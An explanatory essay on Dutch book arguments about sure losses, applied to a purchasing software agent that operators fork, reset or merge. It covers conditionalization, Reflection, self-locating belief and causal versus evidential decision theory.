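# Exploitability of AI agents that are forked, reset or merged

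## Bets, beliefs and agents that can be copied

In decision theory, an agent is exploitable if someone can offer it a set of bets, each acceptable to it when offered, that together lose it money in every possible outcome. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book, or a sure loss, and call whoever offers the bets the bookie. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". It is best known from the argument that people are open to a sure loss if and only if their degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

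The usual versions of that argument concern a single agent who lives one continuous life and forgets nothing, but software agents need not live like that. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that most formal models of reasoning in AI assume perfect recall, and they give several reasons to drop this assumption. Many users may run the same source code at once, without the instances sharing information. Someone may test an agent in a simulation that the deployed agent knows nothing about. Developers may also want an agent to forget, as with the medical system in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which looks for suitable blood donors and has to delete what it learned about the patients it ruled out.

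### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company that runs open-air markets gives a software agent a $1,000 budget to buy what each market needs, including awnings, generators and insurance against bad weather. The agent's state consists of its notes, its record of past conversations, and its beliefs about things like Saturday's weather. The operator can save that state to a file as a checkpoint.

A fork starts two or more running copies from one state. On Monday night the operator might fork the agent so that one copy can haggle with a tent supplier while the other deals with a caterer. The copies agree about everything at the moment of the fork, but an hour later each has read messages that the other has not.

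A reset returns the agent to an earlier state, so it loses what it has learned since. If a negotiation with a tent supplier goes badly on Tuesday, the operator can restore Monday's checkpoint, and the agent will begin the negotiation again without knowing that it has been through it before. The reset doesn't affect the supplier, who keeps the deposit and the signed contract and remembers how much the agent was willing to pay.

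A merge combines the states, beliefs or results of several copies into one. The operator might pool the copies' notes or average their estimates of the chance of rain.

Working software can already fork a state and keep only one of the resulting branches. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux mechanism with which an agent opens several branches from one frozen state, tries a different solution in each, and keeps the first that succeeds. The system discards the rest. The parent state stays frozen so that nobody has to merge conflicting changes.

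### Beliefs as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The traditional way to measure one is to ask for a price. Take a ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday and nothing otherwise, in effect a tiny rain insurance policy. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain values the ticket at 60 cents. It will gladly pay less, it will gladly sell for more, and at exactly 60 cents it is indifferent. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, makes this match between credences and betting prices the first premise of the whole argument, and also the first target for objections, since it fails for anyone who does not value money in proportion to its amount. (Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly take a terrible gamble to get it.)

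The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible gains and losses, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will come about. If the agent's credence in rain is *p* and the ticket costs *q* dollars, the agent gains 1 − *q* if it rains and loses *q* if it does not, so the expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(−*q*) = *p* − *q*.

The $1 ticket is worth buying when its price in dollars is below the credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses a ticket that pays *S* dollars and costs *qS*, which multiplies both the payoff and the price by *S*.

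Now suppose the agent's credences are faulty, with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A bookie sells the agent a ticket on each outcome at the agent's own prices.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, price $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| No-rain ticket, price $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Each purchase has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences, but the two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1, whatever the weather. Buying five hundred such pairs would take $100 out of the budget. The agent also loses if its credences add up to less than 1. If it has a credence of 0.4 in each outcome, the bookie buys both tickets from it for 80 cents in total, and the agent then owes a dollar. A smaller error makes the loss smaller but no less certain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, both credences are 0.51 and the agent loses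 two cents.

Any set of prices that breaks the laws of probability permits a sure loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying those laws do not permit a sure loss, at least when the bookie may use only finitely many bets. The converse matters as much as the theorem. Hájek observes that if every agent were open to a sure loss, the danger would be no reason to prefer one set of beliefs to another. Likewise, a proof that one rule about copies is exploitable means little until somebody shows that a rival rule is safe.

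At 60 cents per ticket the agent is indifferent, so it may refuse to buy. The bookie can avoid this by lowering the price to 59 cents. Each ticket then has an expected gain of one cent, so the agent wants to buy both. It pays $1.18, collects $1 and loses 18 cents. Any sure loss at exactly fair prices remains a sure loss after such discounts, provided they add up to less than the original loss. Authors in this field therefore often use round prices at which the agent is indifferent, and omit the discount.

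An agent can refuse even a sweetened offer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a sure loss costs money only if somebody places the bets and settles them, and a wary agent can decline to deal with strangers at all. This is a fair reply for someone who has no need to bet, but it helps less for a purchasing agent, whose job is to accept good offers from strangers. Such an agent could still check its purchases together and notice that two individually attractive tickets make a bad pair. However, one process has to see both tickets, and forking or resetting the agent can prevent that.

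### Bad bets and swindles

An agent that is immune to sure losses may still make very bad bets. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 in rain when every competent forecaster says 0.3, and it pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. On the forecasters' estimate, it loses 50 cents in expectation, far more than the 18 cents above. But if it rains, the agent comes out 20 cents ahead, so the loss isn't certain, and its credences may still obey the laws of probability. How certain a loss is doesn't determine how large it is. Hájek remarks that anyone would do better to choose the certain loss of a penny over a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

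Deception is a separate problem, because it can exploit even an agent with coherent credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain on Saturday and 0.4 in no rain, and a bookie already knows what the weather will be. If Saturday will be dry, the bookie charges the agent 59 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If Saturday will be wet, the bookie charges 39 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent finds either offer attractive and always loses. Neither ticket guarantees a loss by itself, since each would pay in different weather. The loss is guaranteed by the bookie's method of choosing which ticket to sell, which works only while the agent doesn't know about it. An agent that knew the method would infer the weather from the offer and decline.

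Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets aside schemes in which the bookie exploits information that the agent lacks, because losing to such a bookie does not show that the agent is irrational. The schemes that count against the agent's rules are fair books, which still work when the agent knows the entire scheme. The distinction matters less to an operator, who loses money either way, but it determines the remedy. Better information protects the agent from the first kind of scheme, whereas only a change of rule protects it from a fair book.

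### What a copy does not know

After a fork, the bookie can sell the two rain tickets to different copies. Suppose the copies have read different forecasts, so the first has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and the second has the reverse. Each copy's credences obey the laws of probability. The bookie sells the first a rain ticket and the second a no-rain ticket, at 59 cents each. If the copies pay from a shared account, it loses 18 cents whether or not it rains. It is not obvious that anyone has made a mistake. Hájek reports a comparison by the philosopher David Christensen, who was discussing one person's beliefs at different times. Christensen's point was that a husband and wife with different opinions are jointly open to a sure loss, and nobody thinks either of them irrational for it. Two copies of one program that share a budget fall somewhere between a married couple and a single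 mind.

A copied agent may also not know which copy it is, a kind of ignorance that ordinary agents seldom face. Suppose the operator starts two copies from Monday's checkpoint on two servers, with identical notes and instructions. Each copy may know every fact about the arrangement and still not know which of the two it is. Beliefs about which copy one is, or which run or time this is, are called self-locating beliefs, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. The belief "I am the copy on the first server" is true for one copy and false for the other even though both have the same evidence, whereas "It will rain on Saturday" is either true for both or false for both. Resets create similar uncertainty across time, because an agent restored to Monday's state cannot tell from its memory whether this is its first attempt at Tuesday or its fifth.

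### Two ways to choose

Credences alone do not determine what an agent does, and the two leading theories of choice give different advice when an agent has copies. Suppose the company forks the agent to buy for two markets with separate budgets, and each copy cares only about its own market. A supplier makes both copies the same offer. Each can take a $10 rebate for its own market or waive it, in which case the supplier credits $30 to the other market. The copies run the same code on the same text and cannot communicate. The first copy's gains are shown below, and the second copy's mirror them.

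| | Second copy takes | Second copy waives |
|---|---|---|
| First copy takes | $10 | $40 |
| First copy waives | $0 | $30 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act it expects to have the best effects, holding fixed what its other copies do. The first copy cannot affect what the second does. In every column, taking the rebate brings in $10 more than waiving it, so the first copy takes it. The second copy reasons the same way, and each market ends up with $10.

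Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, given what that act reveals about its copies' choices. Waiving the rebate is strong evidence that the other copy is waiving too, which pays $30, while taking it is strong evidence that the other copy is taking it, which pays $10. So both waive, and each market gets $30. If the copies choose alike with probability *m*, waiving is worth 30*m* and taking is worth 10*m* + 40(1 − *m*), so the agent waives whenever *m* is above two thirds.

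*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) traces the difference to what the agent assumes about its other self. A causal agent assumes its other self could make any possible decision, while an evidential agent assumes its other self will make the same decision it does. The evidential copies end up with more money here, but that does not settle the dispute, because a defender of the causal theory will say that each copy could have made $10 more by choosing differently, given what its twin was going to do anyway.

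Much of the conflict in this example comes from the separate budgets. With a shared account, waiving adds $30 to the common purse and taking adds $10, and both theories favour waiving. The theories can still part company over a shared account, even with only two copies, but a game with three choices shows the split without any coin tosses or differences in what the copies see. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a game in which one agent chooses Left or Right on three occasions and remembers none of the others. The arithmetic is the same for three copies that choose at once. The account receives $200 if nobody chooses Right, $300 if one copy does, nothing if two do, and $100 if all three do. Consider a causal copy that expects the other two to act alike. If they choose Left, its own choice of Right turns $200 into $300. If they choose Right,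 it turns nothing into $100. So all three choose Right and the account gets $100, where three evidential copies would have chosen Left and got $200. (Two copies could not fall into this particular trap. If Right were the better choice whatever the other copy did, then switching them from Left to Right one at a time would raise the total at each step.)

Subtracting $200 from every prize changes nobody's reasoning, but it makes Left equivalent to refusing to play. The three causal copies now lose $100 for certain. This trick requires prizes that depend on the copies' combined choices, whereas a rain ticket pays the same whatever anyone else has bought. Conitzer therefore restricts the positive results about belief to games in which each choice adds a separate amount to the total. A safety proof that relies on such a restriction doesn't cover games that violate it.

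### Which pairings lose, and to whom

An agent needs both a belief rule and a decision rule. The standard belief rule for ordinary evidence is conditionalization, which sets the agent's credence in a claim after learning E to its earlier credence in that claim given E. Self-locating beliefs, such as beliefs about which copy or run the agent is, require a further rule. Under the halfer rule, the agent's credence in a possible world does not depend on how many indistinguishable runs of the agent that world contains. Under the thirder rule, the agent weights its credence in each world by that number. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice and cannot remember having woken before. The decision rule may be causal or evidential, or the agent may follow an ex ante optimal policy, which is the plan for all copies and runs that had the highest expected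 value before any fork or reset.

Whether a bookie can guarantee that an agent loses depends on the agent's combination of belief rule and decision rule. It also depends on what the bookie knows, which may be only what the copy it is betting with knows, or may include dealings that a reset erased from the agent's memory. Finally, it depends on whether the copies share an account, because without one there may be no single party that bears the loss.

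Losing eighteen cents once matters little, and an agent that remembers the loss may revise its prices before the next offer. But if its operator restores it to the same checkpoint every night, the agent starts each day with the same prices. If nobody watches the balance, repeating the trade in the two rain tickets about 5,500 times will empty a $1,000 account.

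## Why the wrong rule for changing beliefs guarantees a loss

Coherent prices protect an agent from a bookie who places all the bets at once. But a purchasing agent has to change its prices as news comes in, and a bookie who returns after the news can profit from how it changes them.

Under conditionalization, an agent that learns E and nothing more moves its credence in H to

*P*(H given E) = *P*(H and E) / *P*(E),

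where both terms on the right are credences from before the news. Let H be rain on Saturday, and let E be a report of an approaching front in Thursday's weather bulletin. On Monday the agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.4 in E and H together, so *P*(H given E) is 0.8. A conditionalizing agent will therefore move to 0.8 if the bulletin reports a front. Suppose this agent follows a more sluggish rule and will move only to 0.6. Its credences can obey the laws of probability on Monday and again on Thursday, and a bookie who knows the rule can still take money from it for certain.

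The philosopher David Lewis found the method. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and gave Lewis full credit. Lewis's own account, *Why conditionalize?*, wasn't published until 1999.

### The three bets

On Monday the bookie sells the agent a conditional ticket for 80 cents. The ticket pays $1 if the bulletin reports a front and it then rains, and the bookie refunds the price if there is no front. The agent finds the price fair because the ticket's expected value at a price of *q* dollars is 0.4 − 0.5*q*, which is zero at 80 cents.

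If Thursday's bulletin reports a front, the agent's credence in rain becomes 0.6, and it will sell the ticket back for 60 cents. It has then lost 20 cents whether or not it rains. If there is no front, the agent gets its refund. The bookie therefore cannot lose on this ticket, but wins only if there is a front. To make the agent's loss certain, the bookie also sells it a side ticket on Monday for 10 cents, which pays 20 cents if the bulletin reports a front. That price is fair given a credence of 0.5 in a front.

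| | Front, rain | Front, no rain | No front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, bought for $0.80 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | $0 |
| Rain ticket, sold on Thursday for $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | no sale |
| Side ticket, bought for $0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The general case needs three letters. Let *d* be the credence in E, *n* the earlier credence in H given E, and *r* the credence in H that the agent will actually adopt on learning E. Suppose *r* is below *n*. Buying at *n* and selling at *r* costs the agent *n* − *r* if E is true and nothing otherwise. The side ticket pays *n* − *r* if E is true and costs *d*(*n* − *r*). Its payout exactly cancels the trading loss, and the agent is left having paid for the side ticket:

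total = −*d*(*n* − *r*), whether or not E is true.

An agent that overreacts, with *r* above *n*, loses in the same way. The bookie buys the conditional ticket from it on Monday and sells it a rain ticket on Thursday. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only when *r* = *n*.

The bookie can again offer small discounts so that the agent prefers each trade to no trade. With the conditional ticket at 79 cents, the buy-back at 61 cents and the side ticket at 9 cents, the agent still loses 7 cents if there is a front and 9 cents if there is not.

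Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, names two assumptions behind the argument. The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn out true, and the agent must be unable to mistake which one. If the agent can misread the evidence, the bets may no longer guarantee a loss. Suppose a garbled bulletin leads both parties to believe in a weather front that does not exist. The conditional ticket is then void and the side ticket is worthless, but the agent has sold a rain ticket for 60 cents. If Saturday is dry, the agent finishes 50 cents ahead.

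### Why conditionalizers are safe

The argument would prove little if conditionalizers could also be led into a guaranteed loss. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that they cannot, provided their credences also obey the laws of probability. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the result and explains the idea behind both proofs, which is to turn Thursday's bets into conditional bets made on Monday.

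Call the agent's gain from Monday's bets *X*, and its gain from whatever it accepts after learning evidence E*ᵢ* *Yᵢ*. The agent accepts *Yᵢ* only if its expected value is at least zero by Thursday's credences. For a conditionalizer, those are simply Monday's credences given E*ᵢ*. So, judged on Monday, the whole series has the expected value

Exp(*X*) + Σ *P*(E*ᵢ*) · Exp(*Yᵢ* given E*ᵢ*),

and no term in it is negative. A series that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so no such series exists.

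The middle step fails for the sluggish agent. By its Thursday credences, 60 cents is a fair price at which to sell a rain ticket, but by its Monday credences given a front, the sale loses 20 cents in expectation. The agent's Monday credence in a front is 0.5, so the expected loss on Monday is 10 cents, exactly the sum that the bookie collects.

Rescorla's proof also rules out schemes that merely give the agent some probability of losing and none of gaining, such as the trades above without the side ticket. The proof covers evidence that had zero probability beforehand. For example, if the possible temperature readings form a continuum, each exact reading has probability zero, and the formula for conditionalization would divide by zero. Rescorla replaces the formula with Andrei Kolmogorov's more general definition of conditional probability.

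This safety requires that the agent learn its evidence with certainty and that the bookie learn the same evidence and no more. The bookie may offer only finitely many bets, because infinitely many bets can each be favourable and still lose money together, even for an agent whose beliefs have no flaw. For his general version, Rescorla also assumes that credences add up correctly over infinite lists of exclusive possibilities. He sets aside several kinds of change, including acquiring new concepts, experiences that shift a credence without making anything certain, and memory loss, even when the agent foresees it.

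### When a bet is fair

A bookie who learns more than the agent can beat an agent that conditionalizes, as the bookie who already knew Saturday's weather did. Briggs's version is a single ticket that pays for rain if the day will be dry, and for dry weather if it will rain. Like Conitzer, Briggs does not count such a scheme against the agent, which would refuse the ticket if it knew how the bookie chose the terms.

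People sometimes state the fair-book condition as a ban on bookies who know something the agent does not. Briggs objects that the bookie's knowledge doesn't matter, since a bookie could deceive an agent unwittingly. Suppose a program sells bets on Saturday's weather, and a fault removes the winning tickets before the agent sees the list. Nobody running the program knows what the weather will be, but an agent that doesn't account for the fault loses every time. A bookie who does know the weather is harmless if the offers would have been the same without that knowledge. The condition should depend on whether the agent correctly understands which offers it will get and under what circumstances.

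Lewis's bookie needs to know the agent's rule, which the agent can also know, but needs no private information about the weather. Even if the bookie showed the agent the whole table on Monday, each trade would still be fairly priced by the agent's credences at the time.

Bets on the agent's own mind are harder to classify. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in rain but is only 90 percent sure that this is its credence. A bookie who can inspect the agent buys from it, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if its credence in rain is 0.5. The agent loses 10 cents in every possible situation where it has its actual credences. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* uses a bet like this to show that a "guaranteed" loss can mean several things, and concludes that such theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality. For the purpose of fair books, the case looks like the ticket that changes sides,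 because an agent that knew the bookie had inspected it and chosen the bet accordingly would have reason to revise its 90 percent before selling.

### Learning the agent's rule

The bookie has to know which way the agent will err. If the agent moved to 0.9 on news of a front, a bookie who had sold it the conditional ticket at 80 cents would have to pay 90 cents to buy it back. Rescorla quotes Lewis as admitting that no strategy is safe against an agent whose departure from conditionalization nobody can foresee.

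Bas van Fraassen used this gap to argue that rationality does not require conditionalization. A person may think over new evidence and reach an opinion that nobody, including that person, could have predicted. Such a person has no rule for the bookie to design the bets around.

However, unpredictability helps the agent only if its new credence could land either above or below its current conditional credence. Suppose the bookie knows only that after a front the agent will settle somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The bookie sells the agent the conditional ticket at 80 cents and buys it back at the new price, which is at most 70 cents, so the agent loses at least 10 cents if there is a front. If the bookie also sells the agent a 5-cent ticket that pays 10 cents on a front, the agent loses at least 5 cents whether or not there is a front. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and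 Lanzani report Richard Pettigrew's general result that an agent is open to a sure loss exactly when its present credences are not a weighted average of those it might adopt later.

Van Fraassen's defence also works better for people than for software, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state. A bookie who has the agent's checkpoint can start a copy, show it a bulletin that reports a front, and see what price it asks for a rain ticket. Repeating the trial from the same checkpoint shows whether the price is fixed and, if not, how far it varies. These trials can't predict a truly random choice on Thursday, but the scheme needs only a fixed price, or a range entirely above or entirely below 80 cents. An agent may therefore have a rule in effect, even if its designers never gave it an explicit one.

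### An agent that looks ahead

If the agent knows its rule as well as the bookie does, it can work out on Monday that the three trades will cost it 10 cents. Isaac Levi argued in 1987 that it would then refuse the first trade, and *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) develops the point with the example of a drinker.

The drinker is sure that nobody could drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that anyone in the drinker's position would believe the opposite once drunk. The drinker has a 50 percent chance of having ten drinks tonight. The bookie offers a first bet that, taken alone, has an expected gain of half a unit. If the drinker gets drunk, the bookie offers a second bet, which then looks excellent, and the two together lose one unit whether or not the driving would be safe. If the drinker stays sober, the first bet alone loses one unit. A drinker who foresees this values the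 first bet at minus one and turns it down. Maher compares the second bet to a tax on winnings, which can also make an apparently good bet not worth taking. He thinks Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason.

The objection goes to the heart of the fair-book condition, since an agent that knows the whole scheme can refuse on Monday.

Skyrms replied to Levi and Maher in 1993 that their escape depends on Monday's refusal preventing Thursday's offer, and that a bookie can make Thursday's offer anyway. Briggs calls the reply compelling. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes the same repair for a related swindle and credits it to Tom Dougherty.

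With the same discounted prices as before, the bookie announces that if there is a front, the agent will be able to sell a rain ticket for 61 cents on Thursday, whatever it does on Monday. The agent knows that it will sell and can do nothing now to prevent it. By its Monday credences, that sale has an expected cost of 9.5 cents. Buying the conditional ticket for 79 cents adds half a cent of expected value, and buying the side ticket for 9 cents adds one cent. An agent with foresight should now buy both, which cuts the expected loss from 9.5 cents to 8 cents but makes a loss certain.

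An agent can still avoid the loss if it can commit to its later actions in advance. Hedden points out that anyone who can do this, and knows it, will not carry out a sequence of actions they would rather avoid. On Monday, the purchasing agent could write into its instructions that it must not sell rain tickets for less than 80 cents after a front. But an agent that fixed all its later prices this way would trade exactly as a conditionalizer does.

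Maher also considers an agent that is unsure whether the second offer will come. At the discounted prices, the two Monday tickets are worth 1.5 cents if no buy-back follows, so an agent that looks ahead will accept them if it puts the chance of a buy-back offer after a front below about 16 percent. The agent may then lose, but Maher sees nothing irrational in taking a gamble with a positive expected value. He compares it to going for a walk, which is not irrational even though a neighbour with a gun could shoot anyone who walks past the house.

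Maher proves that, other things being equal, an agent can always maximize expected utility without violating conditionalization, so he does not recommend ignoring it. Suppose that after a front, someone offers the sluggish agent insurance that pays $1 if it rains, for a premium of 70 cents. The agent declines, although the policy was worth 80 cents by Monday's conditional credence. It has passed up 10 cents of expected value by its own earlier standards, even though no bookie has swindled it.

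An agent can sometimes gain by seeking an answer that will make it overconfident. In one of Maher's examples, a magician who is 90 percent likely to know how a coin will land is so persuasive that anyone who asks him becomes completely certain of his answer. A correct bet on the coin wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so asking him is worth 70 cents on average, while not asking him is worth nothing. A listener who could conditionalize on his answer instead would do at least as well.

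### Does a loss over time show a fault?

In 1984, van Fraassen used Lewis's bets to argue for another principle, which he called Reflection. He replaced E with the claim that the agent will later have credence *r* in H, and concluded that the agent's present credence in H, given that claim, must also be *r*. Under Reflection, Maher's drinker must trust the opinion about driving that ten drinks will produce, which is absurd. If Lewis's method can prove something absurd, perhaps it proves nothing about conditionalization either.

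Briggs tries to separate the two arguments by holding that breaking conditionalization reveals incoherence, whereas breaking Reflection reveals only self-doubt, which may be reasonable in someone who expects to be drunk. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects her test for telling the arguments apart because its standard for coherence is too strict. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues instead that the bets against people who violate Reflection work only if the bookie has infallible access to their credences, while the bets against people who do not conditionalize don't require that access. This is a good reason to treat the arguments differently for people, but a weaker one for software, since a bookie with an exact copy of the agent might come close to infallible access.

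David Christensen, who compared one person's beliefs at different times to those of a husband and wife, rejects both arguments. He holds that betting losses reveal inconsistent beliefs, but that coming to believe the opposite of what one believed on Monday is not like believing both at once. Briggs answers that inference and planning require more agreement between a person's earlier and later selves than between strangers. She thinks conditionalization requires the right amount, since it allows beliefs to change but rules out changes that make no sense from the agent's current point of view.

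Briggs's answer has some force for a purchasing agent, which makes commitments on Monday that it has to complete on Thursday. The operator, though, does not need to settle the dispute. A company whose Monday buyer pays 80 cents for tickets that its Thursday buyer sells for 60 cents is losing money, even if both buyers are perfectly rational. (Betting against two copies at once raises a similar question.)

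Hedden goes further than Christensen and denies that rationality applies to sequences of actions at all. He argues that an agent's only options at any moment are the decisions it can make at that moment. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views knows that he will be right-wing by the age of 60. At 20 he can sign away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make the gift, whatever he does at the other age. Yet at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both, because they cancel out. Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who both end up worse off although neither has chosen irrationally. In his view, bad results over time are at most a symptom of irrationality, and showing that a rule is irrational requires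 a separate argument.

Hedden's argument may well succeed against Lewis's conclusion about rationality, but it offers much less reassurance to whoever builds the agent. The nobleman at 20 cannot decide what he will do at 60, but a designer who picks an updating rule before deployment sets Monday's and Thursday's prices in a single decision. The whole sequence is therefore an option for the designer, and a rule that loses 10 cents in every outcome is a poor choice when another rule avoids the loss.

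### Conditionalizing with a wrong model

An agent that conditionalizes updates from its earlier credences, even if those were bad. Catonini and Lanzani study agents that learn in several steps and may be wrong about how the evidence relates to the facts. In the first of the two kinds of trap they distinguish, the agent never gains, whatever the facts and evidence, and sometimes loses. An agent avoids this trap if and only if it updates each belief from the previous one by Bayes' rule, the formula behind conditionalization. Its model of the evidence can be badly wrong, as long as it does not treat as possible something the evidence rules out.

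In the second trap, the agent may win on some occasions, but whatever the facts are, its average result over the evidence it might have received is never positive and is sometimes negative. Wrong models do expose an agent to this trap. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that bulletins report a front before 80 percent of wet Saturdays and 20 percent of dry ones, when in fact they report a front half the time before either. The agent starts with a 0.5 probability of rain and conditionalizes correctly, moving to 0.8 after a front is reported and 0.2 otherwise. After a front is reported, the bookie sells it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 79 cents. After any other bulletin, the bookie sells it a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, at the same price. If Saturday is wet, the agent gains 21 cents half the time and loses 79 cents the other half, an average loss of 29 cents. The average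 loss is the same if Saturday is dry. Explaining the scheme to the agent will not help, because it believes that each ticket is worth 80 cents.

To be safe from the second trap, an agent must use the correct probabilities for the evidence, and its beliefs after every possible discovery must come from a single starting point. (Strictly, the starting point is a ranked list of beliefs, and the agent turns to a lower one only when the evidence has ruled out those above it.) Catonini and Lanzani illustrate the need for a single starting point with Larry, who is looking for New Year's fireworks. They may be at the square, the marina or the park, and he takes whichever bus comes first. If he finds nothing at the marina, he becomes convinced that they are at the square. At the square he would favour the park, and at the park the marina. In each place he accepts a bet that wins 9 if his new guess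 is right and loses 10 if the fireworks are at the remaining site. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up at the wrong site where he wins 9 or the one where he loses 10, so his bets lose half a unit on average.

Larry may make a profit on any single night. Catonini and Lanzani note that his average loss becomes a real loss for a large population of people like him, or for one person who faces the same problem repeatedly. The purchasing agent faces it repeatedly if the bookie returns every week, and a hundred Saturdays would cost it about $29 unless it noticed from its records that the bulletins were worthless.

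## Agents that forget, facing a bookie who remembers

An agent that conditionalizes stays certain of anything it has learned for certain, but a reset can make it forget something the bookie still remembers. Suppose that on Monday an agent has credence 0.5 that the council has approved a street closure. On Tuesday it reads a notice of approval, moves to 0.99, and pays a bookie 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the council has approved the closure. That night the operator restores Monday's checkpoint. On Wednesday the agent is back at 0.5 and sells the ticket to the same bookie for 50 cents. It has lost 49 cents, whether or not the council approved the closure.

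The agent can work out from the date on its messages that one reset erased one day of its memory, but it doesn't know what it learned that day.

### Should an agent trust its later self?

If the operator had announced the reset in advance, van Fraassen's Reflection principle would have required the agent to change its mind on Tuesday. Write *P*₀ for the agent's credences now and *P*₁ for its credences at some later time. Reflection requires, for every claim A and every number *r*, that

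*P*₀(A given *P*₁(A) = *r*) = *r*.

An agent that obeys this principle treats its later self as an expert. If it is certain that its credence in A will be 0.5, its credence in A is already 0.5. If it is unsure, its present credence is the average of the later credences it might have, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

An agent that violates Reflection is open to van Fraassen's version of Lewis's three bets. Suppose on Tuesday, after reading the notice, the agent sees a 20 percent chance of a reset that night. Without a reset, its credence that the council has approved will stay at 0.99. The bookie sells it a conditional ticket for 99 cents. If there is a reset, the ticket pays $1 if the council has approved. If there is no reset, the bookie refunds the price. The bookie also sells the agent a side ticket for 9.8 cents, which pays 49 cents if there is a reset.

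| | Reset, approved | Reset, not approved | No reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, bought for $0.99 | +$0.01 | −$0.99 | $0 |
| Approval ticket, sold after the reset for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | no sale |
| Side ticket, bought for $0.098 | +$0.392 | +$0.392 | −$0.098 |
| Total | −$0.098 | −$0.098 | −$0.098 |

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) lists three requirements for the scheme. The agent must have a credence in A conditional on its later credence being *r*, must think in advance that *r* is possible, and must still have a credence in A later. If the reset is certain, the bookie can leave out the side ticket, and the agent buys at 99 cents and sells at 50.

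Obeying Reflection would prevent this loss but require an absurd belief. An agent certain of the reset would have to lower its credence in approval to 0.5 on Tuesday, even with the notice of approval in front of it. It would then be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the council has refused.

Briggs describes two well-known cases of this kind. In William Talbott's 1991 case, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget what they ate. Later they will remember only that they had dinner that night and that they have spaghetti one night in ten, so their credence in having eaten spaghetti will be 0.1. Reflection would require them to have a credence of 0.1 now, while they are eating it.

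Frank Arntzenius's 2003 case is stranger because the traveller in it may lose certainty without forgetting anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. A traveller who goes by the mountains keeps the memory of the journey. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks replace the memory of the sea with memories of the mountains. Someone on the mountain path is certain of being there, but foresees that on arrival their credence in having come that way will be one half, since they would have mountain memories either way.

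Van Fraassen (1995) kept the principle. Replying to his critics, he compared most of their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would be dysfunctional while he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen also offered a more general treatment that did not rely on Dutch books.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs keeps Reflection but restricts it. Under her Qualified Reflection, an agent must obey the formula only if it is certain that the evidence it comes to accept will be true, and that its later credence in A will be the one its present credences prescribe for that evidence.

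Under these conditions, the principle follows from the laws of probability and a few idealizations, such as that the agent knows its own present credences. Different pieces of evidence could bring the agent to credence *r* in A. By the first condition, its present credence in A given any one of them is *r*. By the second, it will accept evidence only if it is true. Its present credence in A, given that it will end up at *r*, is therefore an average of these conditional credences, which is also *r*.

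An agent that expects a reset fails the first condition. Briggs has a corrected formula for such agents:

*P*₀(A given *P*₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

*D* is the amount by which the agent expects *r* to exceed the credence its evidence would support. After the reset *r* is 0.5, while the evidence supports 0.99, so *D* is −0.49 and the formula gives 0.99. The agent should therefore keep believing the notice and ignore the coming reset. Briggs grants that the formula is only a consequence of the laws of probability, useful for breaking a hard calculation into easier parts. The correction of 0.49 equals the 49 cents the bookie makes on the ticket.

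The drop from 0.99 to 0.5 also cannot be reinterpreted as learning. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones can count as conditionalization within some larger space of possibilities only if it satisfies a generalized form of Reflection. An agent at 0.99 that is certain to end up at 0.5 does not satisfy it.

Briggs uses her distinction between incoherence and self-doubt to explain how an agent can be right to violate Reflection and still face a sure loss. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who believes that they hold two such beliefs is self-doubting, and they might be right, since people sometimes contradict themselves.

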